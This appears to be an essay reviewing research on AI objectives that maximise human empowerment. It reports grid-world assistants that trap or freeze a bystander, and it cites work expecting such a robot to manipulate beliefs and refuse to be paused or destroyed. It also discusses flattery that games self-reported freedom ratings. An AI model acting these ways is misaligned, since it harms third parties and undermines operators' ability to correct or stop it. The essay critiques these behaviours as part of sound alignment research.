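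Eighteen people tried the empowering assistant and a comparison assistant on a coding problem, in random order and without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the special training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more (p = 0.015, so a result this strong would be unlikely if people had no preference). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. More people rated its suggestions as relevant, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

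Each person accepted roughly 17 of about 208 suggestions from the empowering assistant and 21 of about 333 from the other. People preferred the assistant that interrupted them less, even though they used slightly fewer of its suggestions. Its suggestions were also about half as long, so the study can't show whether people liked it for stopping at decisions or for being brief. Tests with a simulated programmer help a little to separate these explanations. One model trained with the empowering assistant's method led to more than twice as many correct programs as the best alternative, and the alternatives included models trained to write short suggestions of fixed length.

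### What happens to everyone else

Each of these helpers had one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds a bystander. Its test worlds are 5-by-5 grids with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and when either arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant can move the boxes, and its training rewards it only for helping the user.

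The researchers measure the bystander's loss as

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant).

J is the bystander's empowerment, calculated three steps ahead at each moment and summed over the whole run, with later moments given less weight. A positive D means the bystander would have had more control over its surroundings with an assistant that acted at random.

They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to work out the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

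| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Works out the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Others built a narrow passage and waited in it. When a bystander started out trapped in a corner, the assistant learned to leave the bystander there, because the user never needed that corner. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user.

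A theorem in the paper states when such losses add up. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, compared with the random one. Let δ be the least the bystander loses each time, and ε the most it can gain from everything else the assistant does. The bystander ends up worse off whenever

η × δ > ε.

So a crowded room leads to harm only if the assistant uses its opportunities to trade one person's control for another's. Its objective affects how often it does this.

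The results support this. More capable assistants weren't consistently worse for the bystander. Among assistants that maximised empowerment, those that could move any box did less harm than those that could move only boxes next to them. The choice of objective mattered little for weak assistants but a great deal for strong ones.

The low figure of 27%, compared with 96%, may depend on how the researchers estimated the user's empowerment. They suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already allows for those movements and gains less by stopping them. If it had predicted that a frozen bystander would stay still, freezing might have increased the user's empowerment, just as agent A recovered a bit by locking B out of the room.

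The figures also count how often bystanders lost control but don't measure how much they lost. These bystanders never adapt or complain, while a real colleague who kept losing her meeting room to someone's scheduling assistant would presumably do both.

The researchers also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The researchers gave the user and the bystander equal weight, and say there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

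### Everyone's power over the long run

A superintelligent machine would affect everyone, so its objective would have to combine the freedom of a great many people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) does this in steps. The robot estimates how well each person could achieve each goal she might have. It combines these estimates into a measure of each person's power, combines those measures into the power of the whole group at one moment, and then combines the group's power across all future moments into its only reward.

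At each layer, the designers must decide how to combine the numbers. Suppose two people could have 3 units of power each, or one could have 6 and the other none. A simple sum is 6 in both cases. If the designers add the square roots instead, the equal arrangement scores 3.46 and the unequal one 2.45, so the robot will avoid making one person powerful at the other's expense, though it might still do so if the gain were large enough.

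In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham work out how a robot with a similar objective would probably behave. "Soft" maximisation means the robot favours actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest. They expect the robot to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, based on an analysis of simple situations and an experiment in a small grid world. They think such systems might be safer than systems that maximise other rewards, and still very useful.

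Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from some people to others, and sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. They say it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, since the robot would do these things only when they increased people's total power. That may be reasonable if total power is what matters, but a machine that deceives people because it has calculated that they will have more power overrides their judgement, much as Bhushan's benevolent ruler does.

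The calculation also relies on the robot's model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading the robot to calculate that it was empowering people when it wasn't. They say large tests with real people are still needed.

### Choices that use up options

Jacob Cannell has argued on LessWrong that an AI's objective needs to include almost nothing besides empowering humans. Like Franzmeyer and colleagues, he relies on instrumental convergence. People with very different aims need health, knowledge and resources, so an AI that secured these for them would do most of what they wanted without a list of human values. The idea is attractive because instrumental convergence is the main reason to fear a power-seeking machine, and here it becomes a reason to expect help from one.

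His critics answer that people also want things that use up their options. Parents have less time and money after a child is born, and someone who gives away her savings can't spend them later. People usually gather options to use some of them eventually. A machine that maximised people's options might prevent such choices, just as the copilot prevented its player from landing.

Cannell's defenders can reply that when the machine forbids a choice, it removes an option, which should lower the score. This is correct, but the reduction may be too small to matter. Suppose a woman has eight ways of life open to her, and a ninth, joining a strict religious order, that would leave her with only two. While she is free to join, she can reach nine ways of life, which is 3.17 bits. If the machine bars her from the order, she can reach eight, or 3 bits.

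Now suppose the machine expects her to join after one year. Over ten years, leaving her free scores 3.17 + 9 × 1 = 12.17, and barring her scores 10 × 3 = 30. The machine counts the loss of that option as 0.17 bits a year, but it expects to lose far more if she is free to join.

Looking further ahead fixed the problem with the apple in the dead end, because the leader could eat the apple and come out again. It makes this problem worse, because the woman's decision is permanent and each additional year the AI looks ahead adds to the case against letting her make it. The AI's designers could make an exception for religious vows, and then for parenthood, charity and retirement, but they would then be writing the list of human values that Cannell hoped to avoid.

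### Feeling free

Designers might ask people how free they feel instead of counting their options. People know things about their own lives that a formula leaves out, and the woman in the religious order may feel freer than she ever has. This feeling would also be easy to measure, since the machine could ask everyone to rate their freedom out of ten.

However, a machine trying to raise that rating can change people's feelings instead of their circumstances. Suppose the people of a remote village rate their freedom at 5. A railway would raise the rating to 8, at great expense. The machine might get the same result by persuading the villagers that other places aren't worth visiting, or by never mentioning those places. If it praised every decision the villagers made, while secretly arranging for the outcome to be the same whatever they chose, they might rate their freedom at 9.

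Some of this would happen without any plan to deceive. If engineers reward whatever raises the rating, training will strengthen flattery and distraction wherever they raise it. In the same way, training on people's feedback made AI systems more convincing without making them more accurate.

People's feelings of control can also differ from their actual control when nobody is manipulating them. In Du and colleagues' study, people landed almost twice as often with the empowering copilot. They rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with it and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Some players also noticed that the copilot steadied the craft by taking away part of their control over its sideways thrusters. Because players had less control over the engines but reached the landing site more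 often, a single rating can't show whether they were freer.

People's reports are still useful evidence. If a machine calculates that everyone has more options but most people say they feel trapped, designers should suspect the calculations. But the reports are trustworthy only while the machine's objective doesn't reward it for changing them.

### The author of a choice

A Kantian would object to this objective even if the machine could measure freedom perfectly. Kant's formula of humanity requires us to treat people as beings who set their own goals. A machine that maximises people's options treats each person as a container for options, and it can raise the total without consulting her.

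Suppose a woman can do eight things with her evening, and one is playing the piano her father left her. The machine sells the piano and buys her tickets to three concerts with the money. She now has ten options instead of eight, so by this measure the machine has made her freer. A better formula might give the piano more weight, but her complaint is that the machine made a decision that belonged to her, and that would be true even if she liked the concerts.

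Measures based on information also give the least weight to some of the choices people care about most. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could recognise when a person's action is predictable and take it for her. This would be welcome for writing routine code or closing a file. But if a man visits his wife in hospital every evening, his visits are predictable and carry almost no information. An assistant that sent flowers and a well-written message in his place would free him for less predictable activities. But he goes because he promised to, and the promise matters partly because he keeps it himself.

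Supporters of these objectives never claimed to have captured all of this. Salge and Polani intended their measures to work in the background while a robot did some other job, and Du and colleagues recommend combining empowerment with attempts to learn what a person wants. That may be enough for a warehouse robot. The objection matters more for a machine with enough power to arrange people's lives, because it would meet many more cases where raising the count would go against what the person wants.

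### A rule instead of a score

An objective can treat respect as a quantity to increase:

choose the action a that maximises R(a) + λ × F(a),

where R is the reward for the machine's own work, F is everyone's total freedom and λ is how much freedom counts. Or it can treat respect as a constraint on what the machine may do:

choose the action a that maximises R(a), subject to P(a overrides person h) ≤ ε for every person h.

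Here P is a probability and ε is a very small number that can't be zero, because almost anything a machine does has some chance of interfering with someone.

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction in 1974 between trying to minimise violations of people's rights and refusing to violate them oneself. Suppose an assistant can freeze a bystander, which would take 2 bits of empowerment from him and give a user 3. An assistant that maximises total empowerment would freeze him. Designers could protect him by counting his losses double, but the assistant would still freeze him if doing so gave ten users 3 bits each. An assistant forbidden to reduce a bystander's empowerment would leave him alone however many users would benefit.

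Constraints also avoid a problem that Salge and Polani found with ranking goals. Asimov's laws suggest that a robot should maximise human empowerment before considering anything else, but it would never get past that first goal because there is nearly always some way to raise human empowerment slightly. A robot can satisfy a constraint completely and then turn to its other goals.

On the other hand, constraints can be too rigid. Salge and Polani imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. Asimov's laws forbid the scratch. Salge and Polani think the robot should scratch the person anyway, because losing all the robots would do people far more harm in the long run. Many philosophers who believe in constraints would agree, since they allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough. If the robot had time, it could also ask the person, who would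 probably agree, and then the scratch wouldn't override her choice.

A constraint also gives a machine no reason to help. The bystander who started out trapped in a corner would stay there, because the assistant didn't trap him and does nothing to him by leaving him there. An assistant that counted his empowerment would have a reason to let him out. Designers could combine the two approaches by rewarding the machine for giving people more options and forbidding it to remove any without their informed consent. The machine could then offer to buy the piano, and the woman could refuse. Consent obtained by deception or pressure couldn't count, or the machine would have a reason to get good at deceiving and pressuring people.

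The hardest part of writing such a constraint is deciding which choices belong to whom. If two people want the same meeting room, giving it to one disappoints the other, but disappointing someone isn't the same as overriding her. Laws, contracts and customs settle many such cases for people, and a machine could learn a good deal from them. Writing the constraint is still value specification, though probably an easier form than listing everything people care about. Designers would also have to check that the trained machine kept to the constraint in new situations. Shen's penalty for rule-breaking carried over to unfamiliar tasks fairly well, but not perfectly.

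Some decisions are easier to assign, such as whether the machine should keep running. A machine that maximises people's total power might refuse to be paused because it expects them to be worse off without it. If the designers have given the operators that decision, the machine stops when they tell it to, even if it thinks they are wrong.
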